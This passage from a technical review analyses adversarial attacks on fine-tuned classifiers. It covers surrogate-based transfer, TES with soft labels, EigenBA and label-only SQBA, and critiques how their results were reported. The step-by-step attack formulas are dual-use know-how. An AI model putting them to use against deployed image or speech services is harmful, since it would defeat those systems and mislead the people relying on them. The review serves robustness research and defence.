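STL-10, a set of small photographs, is a more realistic case. It has only 5,000 training images, so someone training a classifier on it would naturally start from a network trained on ImageNet (here, an existing version with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels). But that network's 1,000 classes don't match the ten in STL-10.

The proposed solution is to use an auxiliary domain, a second labelled dataset with the target's classes. For a target fine-tuned on STL-10, the attacker fine-tunes the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, which has almost the same classes, and uses the result as the surrogate. The surrogate and target then have almost the same labels and come from the same pretrained network.

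This takes more work than downloading a public network, because the attacker must know the target's classes, find labelled pictures of them and train a whole network. Here, the surrogate was trained on 45,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the target. Even so, the two datasets share only nine classes, and the experiment leaves out the tenth. If the classes are a firm's employees, no public dataset will have the right labels.

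A few labelled examples may be enough, however. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) attacks classifiers for electrical brain recordings, built on public encoders. The attacker runs a small labelled set of recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class. A recording's similarity to each average then serves as its score for that class, much like the distances to class centroids in *Headless Horseman*. FGSM can then use a loss based on the correct labels without the attacker training a surrogate, but the attacker still needs to know the classes and have examples of each.

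### Accuracy under attack on handwritten digits

The clearest figures come from a target model for USPS and a surrogate for MNIST. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the target still gave the correct label at a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.125$:

| Training | What the two models share | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Architecture and classes | Above 80% |
| Common ancestor | The above, and starting weights from SVHN | 70.59% |
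| Fine-tuned | The above, except that the target starts from the finished surrogate | 17.53% |

Pixel values in this paper run from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1. The budget of 0.125 therefore corresponds to 0.0625 on the usual scale, or about 16 of the 255 steps in an image file.

Knowing the architecture did not help the attacker much. When the target was trained from scratch, it kept more than 80% accuracy at every budget tested, even though the attacker had the right architecture and a surrogate that classified the same ten digits. The attack did most of its damage only when the target started from the surrogate's weights.

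The 17.53% is probably an extreme case, because the target's training set had only 74 images, about 1% of USPS. Training used batches of 128, so each pass through the data updated the weights only once. The target could also already recognize handwritten digits before this training. It may have ended up so close to the attacker's model that the attack was nearly white-box.

The amount of training may also explain why a common ancestor helped so much less. In that case, the attacker also trained their copy of the ancestor further, on 60,000 MNIST images, with about 469 updates per pass. Much of the difference between the two models could therefore have come from the attacker's own training. If so, an attacker who adapts a public model should change it as little as possible, but the paper does not test this.

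Starting both models from the same pretrained model did not always help the attack. When the surrogate learned house numbers and the target learned synthetic digits on coloured backgrounds, the attack transferred less well, by the paper's measure, if both started from an MNIST model than if they were trained separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST's black-and-white handwriting is too different from both tasks. If so, the two models probably each changed a great deal and in different ways.

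*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) is a larger test of shared origins. It covers 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are pictures that software has altered or generated. The detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, succeeded 9.39 percentage points more often when surrogate and target had the same kind of pre-training, and 22.34 points more often when they had the same architecture. With an attack designed to survive small rotations and shifts, the differences were 21.25 points for pre-training and 13.48 points for architecture.

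The benefit of shared pre-training in this test can't come only from shared weights, because most of the pairs compared have different architectures. The models in those pairs had the same sort of pre-training but could not have started from the same weights. When two models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, part of the attacker's advantage may therefore come from that model's training data.

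### Measuring transfer against a white-box attack

Some models are easier to fool than others by any method, so accuracy under a transferred attack doesn't show how well the attack transferred. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues define

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w},$$

where $a_b$ is the target's accuracy under the black-box attack and $a_w$ its accuracy under white-box FGSM, which uses the target's own gradient. A low $\gamma$ means that the surrogate's gradient is nearly as useful as the target's.

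If white-box FGSM reduces a model's accuracy to 40% and the transferred attack reduces it to 60%, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the transferred attack instead reduces it to 30%, $\gamma$ is −0.25, which means the attacker did better with another model's gradient than with the target's own. $\gamma$ was negative for the fine-tuned USPS model at $\varepsilon = 0.125$, so white-box FGSM must have left that model with more than 17.53% accuracy.

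A negative $\gamma$ means that FGSM missed damaging perturbations within its budget. The best possible white-box attack can never do worse than a transferred attack with the same budget, because an attacker with full access to the target could also submit the surrogate's adversarial example.

This also makes $\gamma$ awkward for comparing models. If two models both keep 60% accuracy under a transferred attack, but white-box FGSM leaves one with 30% and the other with 50%, their $\gamma$ values are 1 and 0.2. The transferred attack was equally effective on both, but the model on which FGSM works badly looks more exposed to transfer than it is. The raw accuracies on USPS don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that fine-tuned models are vulnerable to attacks from their source model.

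### Whether fine-tuning makes a model more robust

The "two sides" in the paper's title refer to a second, contrasting finding that fine-tuned models were more robust to white-box FGSM than models trained from scratch. On MNIST, with SVHN as the source and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 50.86% to 84.96%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may be harder to fool because their loss changes more slowly around each image. They base this on measurements of the norm of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$, which tended to be smaller for fine-tuned models.

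But a gradient can also be small because the model is confident. With two classes, let $m$ be the lead of the correct class's logit over the other, and $p$ the probability of the correct class. Then

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x m.$$

If the lead is 2 and $\nabla_x m$ has norm 1, the gradient has norm 0.12. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change the label the model gives any image, so the model is just as easy to fool, but the gradient's norm falls to about 0.00000002. Small gradients alone are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

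They don't directly explain why FGSM failed either, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. A likelier weakness is that FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for its whole step, although the best direction changes along the way if the loss curves. The fine-tuned models' advantage grew with the budget, and a single gradient is least reliable over long steps. PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each small step, would have been a much better test. The negative $\gamma$ on USPS already shows that FGSM overestimated the robustness of one fine-tuned model.

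Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage may still be real, since the models trained from scratch had little data. The MNIST target in this comparison had 600 training images. When Zhang and colleagues reduced that to 50 and used a smaller budget, the model trained from scratch kept 71.45% accuracy under attack and the fine-tuned one kept about 85%. As the data shrank, the results of the model trained from scratch got much worse, while the fine-tuned model's hardly changed.

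*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports the opposite result, that fine-tuned models are more sensitive to adversarial changes than models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, where training from scratch already gave good accuracy, pre-training improved accuracy very little and made the model much less robust. Full fine-tuning gave better accuracy and robustness than partial fine-tuning. The two papers may be compatible if pre-training mainly improves robustness when the model's owner has too little data to train well from scratch. Either way, results from a one-step attack can't show that fine-tuning makes models robust in general.

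### How far the weights moved

Wang and colleagues had already found one fully fine-tuned model easy to attack, the ant and bee classifier from PyTorch's tutorial. Feature matching had a targeted success rate of 87.4% on it, almost as high as when they retrained only the last layer. They think the attack worked because they trained the model for only 25 epochs (passes through the data) at a low learning rate of 0.001, which changed the weights very little.

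Since that model has only two classes, its result should be compared with untargeted success on the flower model, which was 37.25% even though the attacker had three times the budget and any of 101 wrong classes counted as success. How far the weights moved is a better explanation for the difference than the number of retrained layers, which can't explain it because both owners had retrained every layer. It also fits most of the results on fully fine-tuned models.

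It is easy to see why short, gentle training limits that distance. Plain gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ at each step by the learning rate $\eta$ times a gradient $g_t$, so after $T$ steps

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|.$$

A low learning rate and few steps both reduce the right-hand side. A source model that already suits the new task also reduces it, because its errors, and therefore its gradients, are small from the start. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026), a study of how to choose a source dataset, measured this distance during fine-tuning and found that the weights moved less when the source data resembled the new data.

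This fits another of the 2020 experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues built two MNIST models with the same amounts of data, one from a USPS source and one from an SVHN source. The model with the more similar source, USPS, was more vulnerable to examples from its source. Distance isn't the only possible reason, because a network trained on handwriting probably has a more useful gradient for handwritten digits, whether or not the target inherited its weights.

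Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, test the effect of distance more directly. In federated learning, many participants train copies of one model on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies. Any two participants' models therefore have a recent common ancestor. If the loss can't change faster than some constant $c$ times the change in the weights, then for an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ made on the attacker's model $A$ and sent to the target $B$,

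$$|\ell(f_A(\hat{x}),y) - \ell(f_B(\hat{x}),y)| \le c\,\|\theta_A - \theta_B\|.$$

An example that causes a high loss on the attacker's model must then also cause a high loss on any model close enough to it. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, attack success fell sharply as the distance between the models' weights grew. But ordinary federated training did not move the weights far enough apart to protect the models. Even when the participants had very different mixtures of classes, undefended models were less than 1% accurate under attack, probably because each copy trained for only three epochs before the next averaging.

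The inequality guarantees that models with nearby weights behave similarly, but models with distant weights can behave similarly too. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. Fine-tuning is unlikely to do that, so the distance between weights is a reasonable guide to how much the features have changed, which is what matters to the attacker.

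Owners who see that fine-tuning has changed their model's features on ordinary images may be too confident that it will resist attacks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* compared the features of pre-trained vision transformers with those of their fine-tuned versions and found that they were more similar on adversarial images than on clean ones, so the weaknesses had apparently survived training better than the features in general. In tests on brain recordings, Cong and colleagues likewise found that attacks made on the public encoder transferred both to fully fine-tuned models and to models with only a new classifier.

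More training data does not necessarily mean more protection. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned public speech recognition models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and made adversarial recordings using only the public versions. The added noise had at most about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech, but it raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. In a separate test on Polish, they increased the training data from 30 hours to 1,000. The fine-tuned models made fewer and fewer mistakes on clean recordings, but their error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

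Nafez and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and does not come from a lack of data. A less pessimistic explanation is that the fine-tuned models stayed close to the public ones. The public models could already transcribe Polish, so fine-tuning on even 1,000 hours of it may have changed their weights only a little.

Their defence shows that the direction of the movement also matters. It trains the target on adversarial recordings, some made on the public model and some using the gradients of both models. It also keeps the target's features for an attacked recording close to the public model's features for the clean one. This is nearly the reverse of the neuron distance defence, which pushes features away from the source. With the same low learning rate and four epochs as ordinary fine-tuning, their defence reduced the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%,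 while the rate on clean recordings rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

If a fine-tuned model has been trained to resist attacks made on its public source model, an attacker who knows this can train a surrogate from the same public model, using the same procedure but different recordings. On Polish and Portuguese, attacks made on such a surrogate caused error rates of 37% to 49% in the target, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks made on the public model.

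## An attack that crosses both task and architecture

The 2020 attack on fully fine-tuned models still assumed that the attacker knew the target's architecture and had an auxiliary dataset with the right labels. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues dropped both assumptions. They say the attacker needs to know only that the target is a fine-tuned model and which data its source model was trained on (ImageNet, in all their experiments). The attacker can also send the target a limited number of images and read its scores.

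They define two settings for black-box attacks on fine-tuned models, or BAFT:

- In cross-domain BAFT (CD-BAFT), the attacker holds the exact source model. The owner of a product classifier might have started from an ImageNet VGG16, for example, and the attacker happens to have picked the same one.
- In cross-domain cross-architecture BAFT (CDCA-BAFT), the attacker holds a model with a different architecture that learned from the same data, such as an ImageNet ResNet-50.

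An attacker who has identified the source model by fingerprinting is in the cross-domain setting. If fingerprinting fails, the attacker can still guess that the source model was trained on ImageNet and try the cross-architecture attack.

The attack, Transferred Evolutionary Strategies (TES), works the same way in both settings. The attacker trains a network to produce adversarial examples for the source model, then uses queries to adapt them to the target model.

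### Searching a compressed space

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, introduced TREMBA, the attack that TES extends. The attacker first trains a generator, which has two parts. An encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a much shorter vector $z = E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ turns that vector into a perturbation:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \tanh(D(z)).$$

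The function tanh only gives values between −1 and 1, so the result always stays within the budget $\varepsilon$. For an untargeted attack, training adjusts both parts to reduce

$$\max\Big(F_A(\hat{x})_y - \max_{k\neq y} F_A(\hat{x})_k,\; -\delta\Big),$$

where $F_A$ gives the source model's logits and $y$ is the image's true class. If the true class has a logit of 9 and its closest rival has 6, the loss is 3. It becomes negative when the rival takes the lead, and stops falling once that lead reaches $\delta$.

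Zhang and colleagues trained their generator on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 labelled images. Both the images and the labels come from the source domain, so it doesn't matter during training that the target has different classes. The attacker can then give the generator an image from the target's task and get a perturbation for it without querying the target model.

For a targeted attack, the generator learns to raise the logit of one chosen class, so the attacker needs a separate generator for each class. When Huang and Zhang targeted "tench", a kind of fish, the perturbations contained patterns like fish scales. They think such patterns transfer better than PGD's noise-like perturbations because networks generally use features like scales to recognise the class.

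If the generator's first attempt fails, the attacker searches for a better perturbation by changing $z$ instead of the pixels. TREMBA estimates the gradient from queries, much as Ilyas and colleagues do, but with respect to $z$, which has fewer entries than the image. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet VGG19, with four other ImageNet networks as sources, TREMBA succeeded on 98.47% of images with an average of 853 queries. The same kind of search over pixels succeeded on 94.86% with an average of 12,283 queries.

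The generator helps mainly because it has learned which changes fool a network, not just because it allows a shorter vector. AutoZOOM, another attack, also uses a shorter vector, but its decoder learned only to reproduce images, and its success rate in the same test was 25.80%.

### Soft labels

TREMBA uses the source model only to train the generator, while TES also uses it during the search. At every step of that search, the attacker computes a surrogate gradient, which shows how a change in $z$ would affect the source model's output, and tries that direction more often than others. Computing this gradient requires a label that is one of the source model's classes.

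Zhang and colleagues' solution is the soft label. To represent class $k$ of the target model, the attacker runs $n_k$ pictures of that class through the source model $f_A$ and averages the probabilities:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j:\,y_j=k} f_A(x_j).$$

For artistic pictures of alarm clocks, this gives the mixture described earlier, mostly "analog clock" with some "stopwatch" and "wall clock". The attacker measures how far the source model's output for the altered image is from this mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gradient of this divergence with respect to $z$ is the surrogate gradient.

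A soft label doesn't have to describe the class well. For artistic pictures of keyboards, "crossword" comes second with a probability of 0.24, presumably because both are grids of letters. For clip art of beds, the most likely class is "envelope", at only 0.10. The attacker needs a record of how the source model responds to such pictures, and this can be useful even if the class names make no sense.

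### Searching around the surrogate gradient

The search method comes from *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which addresses how to minimise a function when its true gradient is unavailable but a related, possibly biased gradient is known. Plain random search is slow, and following the biased gradient directly can miss the minimum. The method instead draws random directions from a distribution stretched along the gradient the attacker has.

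Let $U$ be the surrogate gradient scaled to length 1, and $d$ the number of entries in $z$. TES draws random vectors $\nu$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma$, where

$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{d}I_d + (1-\alpha)\,UU^\top.$$

The identity matrix $I_d$ spreads the noise evenly over all directions, and $UU^\top$ adds more along the surrogate gradient. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the surrogate's influence on the search, while setting $\alpha = 0$ restricts the search to the direction of the surrogate gradient.

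Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 100$. Leaving out the common factor $\sigma^2$, the variance in any direction perpendicular to the surrogate gradient is $0.5/100 = 0.005$. Along the surrogate gradient it is $0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505$, which is 101 times as large. However, there are 99 perpendicular directions, so on average about half of a random vector's squared length lies along the surrogate gradient.

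The attacker then tests each random vector in both directions. Let $\hat{x}_+$ and $\hat{x}_-$ be the images that the decoder makes from $z + \nu_i$ and $z - \nu_i$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the attack loss on the target model $f_B$, the gradient estimate is

$$g = \frac{\beta}{\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nu_i\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_+, y; f_B) - \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_-, y; f_B)\big],$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs and $\beta$ sets the scale. If moving along $\nu_i$ raises the loss and moving the other way lowers it, the difference is positive, and the update $z \leftarrow z - \eta g$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves away from $\nu_i$. The attacker repeats this until the target model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out. Zhang and colleagues used 20 pairs, or 40 queries, per step, so their limit of 2,100 queries allows about 50 steps.

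The random vectors are equally likely to point along the surrogate gradient or against it. The surrogate therefore gives the attacker only a line to search along, and the attacker uses the target's responses to choose which way to move. A surrogate gradient exactly opposite to the true gradient is as useful as one that matches it, and it is useless only if it is perpendicular to the true gradient.

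Maheswaranathan and colleagues show that, on average, the estimate is proportional to $\Sigma$ times the true gradient. In the example, this makes the component along the surrogate 101 times too large relative to the others, but it can't reverse any component. A small enough average step therefore still lowers the loss.

They also work out when to give the surrogate more weight. With one pair of queries per step, the attacker should search only along the surrogate gradient if its correlation with the true gradient is at least $\sqrt{5/(d+4)}$, and ignore it if the correlation is at most $\sqrt{1/d}$. For $d = 100$, these thresholds are about 0.22 and 0.10. For an uncompressed picture with 270,000 values, a correlation of about 0.004 would be enough to rely on the surrogate alone. Compressing the search makes random directions more useful, so the surrogate gradient adds less. An attacker usually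 doesn't know the correlation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked well and used it in all their experiments, while Zhang and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75.

### Product photographs with the right and the wrong source model

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned an ImageNet VGG16 on each style and attacked each resulting model with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker had either the same ImageNet VGG16 or an ImageNet ResNet-50. In the targeted attacks, the target label was always "TV".

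They report a fool rate, which is the share of all test images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly (or as "TV") after it. It can't exceed the model's ordinary accuracy, which on product photographs was about 90.7%. These are the fool rates for that task:

| Attack | Untargeted, VGG16 source | Untargeted, ResNet-50 source | Targeted, VGG16 source | Targeted, ResNet-50 source |
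|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no queries | 36.26% | 26.46% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PGD, no queries | 72.75% | 17.00% | 5.15% | 0.11% |
| Generator, no queries | 85.59% | 43.02% | 0.92% | 0.00% |
| TREMBA | 88.63% | 84.57% | 48.11% | 23.60% |
| TES | 89.30% | 87.05% | 59.79% | 32.99% |
| Mean queries, TREMBA | 66 | 371 | 1,410 | 1,841 |
| Mean queries, TES | 51 | 227 | 1,261 | 1,725 |

Without queries, a mismatch between the source and target architectures halves the generator's untargeted fool rate. The mismatch hurts PGD even more, and when the source is a ResNet-50, PGD does worse than the one-step FGSM. PGD's 40 steps probably fit the perturbation to details of the source model, many of which survive fine-tuning but are absent from a network with a different architecture.

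An untargeted attacker who can query the target recovers almost all of this loss. The fool rate of TES falls by only 2.25 points when the architecture is wrong, though the mean number of queries rises from 51 to 227. The extra queries cost about 42 cents per image at the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, $2.40 per thousand. The attacker also learns from the queries whether an image has worked, which is useful because it is hard to know in advance. Katzir and Elovici, cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether an adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model.

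The mean query counts almost certainly include each failed attack as 2,100 queries, the maximum allowed, since they are close to 2,100 in the tests where most attacks fail. If so, a successful untargeted attack took about 20 queries on average with the right source model and about 150 with the wrong one. The first average is so low because the generator's first image usually worked.

In targeted attacks, queries make up for much less of the loss from using the wrong architecture. TES still fooled the target on 32.99% of images, but that is little more than half its success rate with the right architecture. The limit on queries may explain part of the gap. Huang and Zhang allowed up to 50,000 queries per image on ImageNet, and an attacker who made more queries here might also do better than 32.99%.

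The product photographs are a poor test of how much a targeted attack without queries depends on architecture, because such attacks failed on them even with the right source model. The drop is clearer on the art pictures, where the generator alone had a targeted fool rate of 39.54% with the VGG16 source and 0.00% with the ResNet-50 source. PGD's rate fell from 26.57% to 0.42%.

A gradient from the wrong architecture is still a useful hint, even when a finished adversarial example made with it fails. The only major difference between TES and TREMBA is the surrogate gradient, so the gap between them is a fair measure of its value. In targeted attacks with the ResNet-50 source, TES beat TREMBA by 11.09 points on art, 9.39 on product photographs and 11.73 on ordinary photographs. With the right source model, the gains were 3.14, 11.68 and 5.80 points. (TREMBA left more room for improvement in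 the cross-architecture tests, so this doesn't mean that the ResNet-50's gradient was better.)

### Two changes at once

When a ResNet-50 replaces the VGG16 as the source, the attacker loses both the right architecture and the weights the owner started from. Zhang and colleagues did not test a VGG16 trained separately on ImageNet, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop comes from each loss. An attacker who knows the architecture can often download the right weights too, but the distinction matters when the source model is private.

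A transfer test by Lei and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They trained a generator against one ResNet18 encoder and used it on eight others that had the same architecture and the same pre-training images, CIFAR-10, but different training methods, so the eight shared no training history with the attacker's encoder. Without any queries, the average targeted success rate was between 56% and 81%, depending on which encoder the attacker had used. Rates for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%.

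An attack can therefore transfer well between separately trained weights if the architecture and the data match. This was an easy case, because the images in the final task also came from CIFAR-10. The result still suggests that the loss Zhang and colleagues found is at least partly due to the architecture.

### When the new task looks unlike the source data

Clip art was much harder to attack than the other styles, even with the exact source model. The generator alone fooled the clip art model on 16.04% of images, and PGD did so on 11.34%, out of a possible 76.17%. TES raised the fool rate to 48.80% but needed over 1,000 queries on average. Using the wrong architecture lowered that rate only to 45.36%, so having the right source model helped little on this task. The targeted fool rate fell more, from 29.07% to 12.90%.

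Zhang and colleagues note that clip art is the style least like ImageNet, and suggest that TES barely improves on TREMBA there because knowledge of the source domain gives the attacker little information about clip art. The vagueness of the soft labels can't be the main reason for the low fool rates there, though, because the generator and TREMBA don't use soft labels and also did badly.

Two explanations remain. Fine-tuning on drawings may have moved the VGG16's weights further than fine-tuning on photographs did, or drawings with flat colours and strong outlines may be harder to attack with small changes. A white-box attack on the same models would help decide between them, since it would do well in the first case and badly in the second, but Zhang and colleagues report none.

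### The contribution of each part

Three further experiments, all on the art pictures, test parts of the method separately.

Without the generator, TES becomes the search over pixels with stand-in labels described earlier. With the generator, the fool rate was about 20 points higher in the untargeted attack, at 71.60%, and about 55 points higher in the targeted one, at 64.02%. The untargeted attack also needed an average of 68 queries, less than a tenth as many as without the generator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching the compressed space makes the attack more effective and requires fewer queries. But removing the generator also removes the search's starting image, which fools the model on 65.43% of pictures in the untargeted attack and 39.54% in the targeted one before any searching. Most of the difference may therefore come from the starting image. A fairer comparison would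 have started the search over pixels from the generator's image.

Of the values Zhang and colleagues tried, $\alpha = 1$, which makes the search ignore the surrogate gradient, gave the lowest fool rate and needed the most queries. The surrogate gradient therefore helps, but this doesn't show that soft labels are the best way to get one. They didn't compare soft labels with a simpler choice, such as the single most similar ImageNet class.

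They also attacked a ResNet-50 target, whose accuracy limited the untargeted fool rate to 80.04%:

| Source model | Generator alone | TES | Mean queries, TES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the right one) | 49.38% | 78.40% | 164 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.63% | 72.22% | 528 |
| VGG16 | 12.14% | 61.11% | 819 |

They attribute the difference between the two wrong sources to DenseNet-161 being a more expressive network. Another possibility is that it is more like the target, since DenseNet and ResNet both have shortcuts that skip layers and VGG16 has none. But similarity can't be the full explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the fool rates were not. On the same pictures, TES reached 96% of the possible fool rate with a ResNet-50 source against a VGG16 target, but only 76% with a VGG16 source against a ResNet-50 target.

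VGG16 may also be an easy target. With the right source model and no queries, the generator reached 91% of the possible fool rate on VGG16 and 62% on ResNet-50. Every target in the main experiment was a VGG16, so the small drop it found from crossing architectures probably understates the usual drop. Against the ResNet-50, the attack did 17 points worse with a VGG16 source and needed five times as many queries.

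### What the attacker still has to know

TES removes the assumptions about frozen layers and architecture, but it needs more than the two facts that Zhang and colleagues list.

The largest addition is a set of labelled pictures of the target's classes, which the attacker uses to compute the soft labels. Zhang and colleagues criticise the 2020 attack for requiring a labelled auxiliary domain, and say TES avoids this. TES needs far fewer pictures, since averaging predictions takes less data than training a surrogate, but the attacker must still know the classes and have examples of them. The art training set has about 30 pictures per class, and the method has no stated minimum.

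An untargeted attacker could probably do without these examples. The source model's prediction for the clean image is a soft label based on one image, and the generator's first perturbation moves the image away from that prediction, so the gradient isn't zero. The attacker would then need only the clean image and its correct label. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

The attacker must also see the model's scores. The loss uses logits, which most services don't return, but probabilities work too, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. An untargeted attack needs the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. A targeted attack needs the chosen class's score from the start, when it may be far too low to appear in the output of a service that returns only its top few classes.

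The targeted tests use only one target class, "TV", which is convenient because ImageNet has a matching "television" class. The targeted generator is trained to raise the logit of a class in the source model, and ImageNet has no such class for a target like "batteries". An attacker could instead train the generator towards a soft label or a similar-looking class, but the success rates for "TV" are weak evidence of how well that would work.

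Knowledge of the source data also matters. In every test, the source model, the generator and the target's pre-training all used ImageNet, and many Office-Home classes closely resemble ImageNet classes. Suya and colleagues note that attacks work better when the attacker's data partly overlap with the target's than when there is no overlap. If the maker of the source model never published its training data, the attacker has to find a substitute, and these experiments don't show how well a substitute would work.

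Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They found that many supposedly black-box attacks rely on the target's training data or on knowing how many classes the target has, which inflates the reported success of transfer. TES may remove some of that inflation during its search, because it uses queries to correct a poor start. But its attacker knows the list of classes, and the results for the generator alone come from a source model trained on the same data as the target's ancestor.

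Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for owners who may retrain every layer, but their implementation details omit the learning rate and number of epochs for the target models. The training sets were small, so the weights may not have changed much. If so, the cross-domain results come from lightly tuned models, and an owner who trained for longer on more data could be better protected.

### The contrast with the 2018 result

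FGSM fooled the product model on 36.26% of images when it used the exact VGG16 source. In 2018, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against whole source models, and fewer than 0.3% of them fooled their target models. No experiment compares the two results directly, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

The most likely reasons are the attack and the size of the change. The 2018 examples probably crossed the source model's decision boundary only slightly. TES and the methods compared with it can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and the generator learns to make the wrong class score higher by a margin.

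The budget doesn't explain everything, because Wu and colleagues had little success with FGSM either. Their target models recognised faces and traffic signs, while the Office-Home models recognise objects much like those in ImageNet. A change that makes the source model less likely to recognise a clock has a good chance of doing the same to the target. Any change of that size may also be enough to make the target misclassify some Office-Home images. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for random noise, which would have shown how often this happens.

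### Using only the surrogate's features

TES constructs a substitute for the missing labels. EigenBA, the attack Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2022) present in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, uses only the surrogate's features, so the surrogate needs no labels and can be a model that never had a classification head. EigenBA also needs no generator or extra pictures.

They treat the target as if it were the surrogate's feature extractor $h$ followed by an unknown function $\tilde{g}$. The gradient of the target's score for class $y$ then splits into two factors:

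$$\nabla_x F_y = J^\top\, \nabla_z \tilde{g}_y, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The attacker can compute $J$, which gives the effect of every pixel on every feature, but can learn about $\tilde{g}$ only through queries. To get the most out of each query, the attacker tests the pixel changes that move the features furthest for their size. These are the right singular vectors of $J$ with the largest singular values. A change along a direction with singular value 10 moves the features ten times as far as a change of the same size along a direction with singular value 1.

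For each such direction, the attacker subtracts a small step from the image and queries the target for its scores. If the true class becomes less likely, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries adding the step. Zhou and colleagues prove that these directions are the most efficient choice if nothing is known about the gradient of $\tilde{g}$. TES instead uses soft labels as a guess about that gradient.

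The most relevant test of EigenBA used an ImageNet ResNet-18 as the surrogate to attack a ResNet-50 that recognised 1,000 non-ImageNet classes from WebVision, a collection of web images. The two models differed in architecture, labels and training data. EigenBA succeeded on 95.8% of images with a mean of 861 queries, about 19% fewer than the 1,068 used by SimBA-DCT, which has no surrogate and succeeded on 95.7%. When the two models were ResNet-18s trained on the closely related CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, EigenBA needed 99 queries instead of 436.

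These figures aren't directly comparable with those for TES, because EigenBA limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. That length averaged 4.4 on WebVision. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, so EigenBA's changes were smaller overall. Zhou and colleagues also describe the target as trained on WebVision, not fine-tuned from an ImageNet model, so the test shows how useful a surrogate is when it and the target don't come from the same pretrained model.

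Using a surrogate doesn't always save queries. In the WebVision test, two simpler ways of using the same ResNet-18 needed 1,375 and 1,713 queries, more than SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogate. Zhou and colleagues also gave EigenBA an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 target and set random weights in it to zero. With 30% of the weights missing, the copy's features supported an accuracy of only 69.36%, compared with 89.19% for the intact model. EigenBA still needed less than half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. With half the weights missing, it needed 700 queries instead of 440. Rough features are enough to help, which may be why a surrogate with a different architecture and different classes can still save queries.

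### When the target shows only its label

TES and EigenBA both need scores. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, combine a surrogate with queries that return only the predicted class. Their attack, SQBA, starts from an adversarial example made on the surrogate and moves it back towards the original image until it reaches the edge of the wrong class. To choose the next move, SQBA computes the surrogate's gradient at several points between the original image and the altered one. It keeps the gradient that brings the image closest to the original while the target still misclassifies it. When the surrogate's gradients stop helping, SQBA estimates directions by making random changes to the image and using the labels the target returns.

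With a ResNet-18 surrogate, SQBA fooled an ImageNet VGG16 on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. The best of four other label-only attacks reached 11.4% and 40.8%. Against EfficientNet-b3, a newer convolutional network, SQBA's success rates were 33.8% and 55.2%. The allowed change was large, up to a tenth of the image's Euclidean length. For a 224 by 224 picture with typical pixel values around 0.5, that is about 19, compared with at most 12 under a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

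SQBA crosses architectures but not tasks. Its surrogate and target had the same classes and training data, and it needs the image's true label to compute the surrogate's gradient. For a fine-tuned target, a soft label could replace the true label. Zhang and colleagues left label-only attacks for future work, and Park and colleagues tested only models with matching labels, so neither paper shows whether the combination works.

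### Later work on one difficulty at a time

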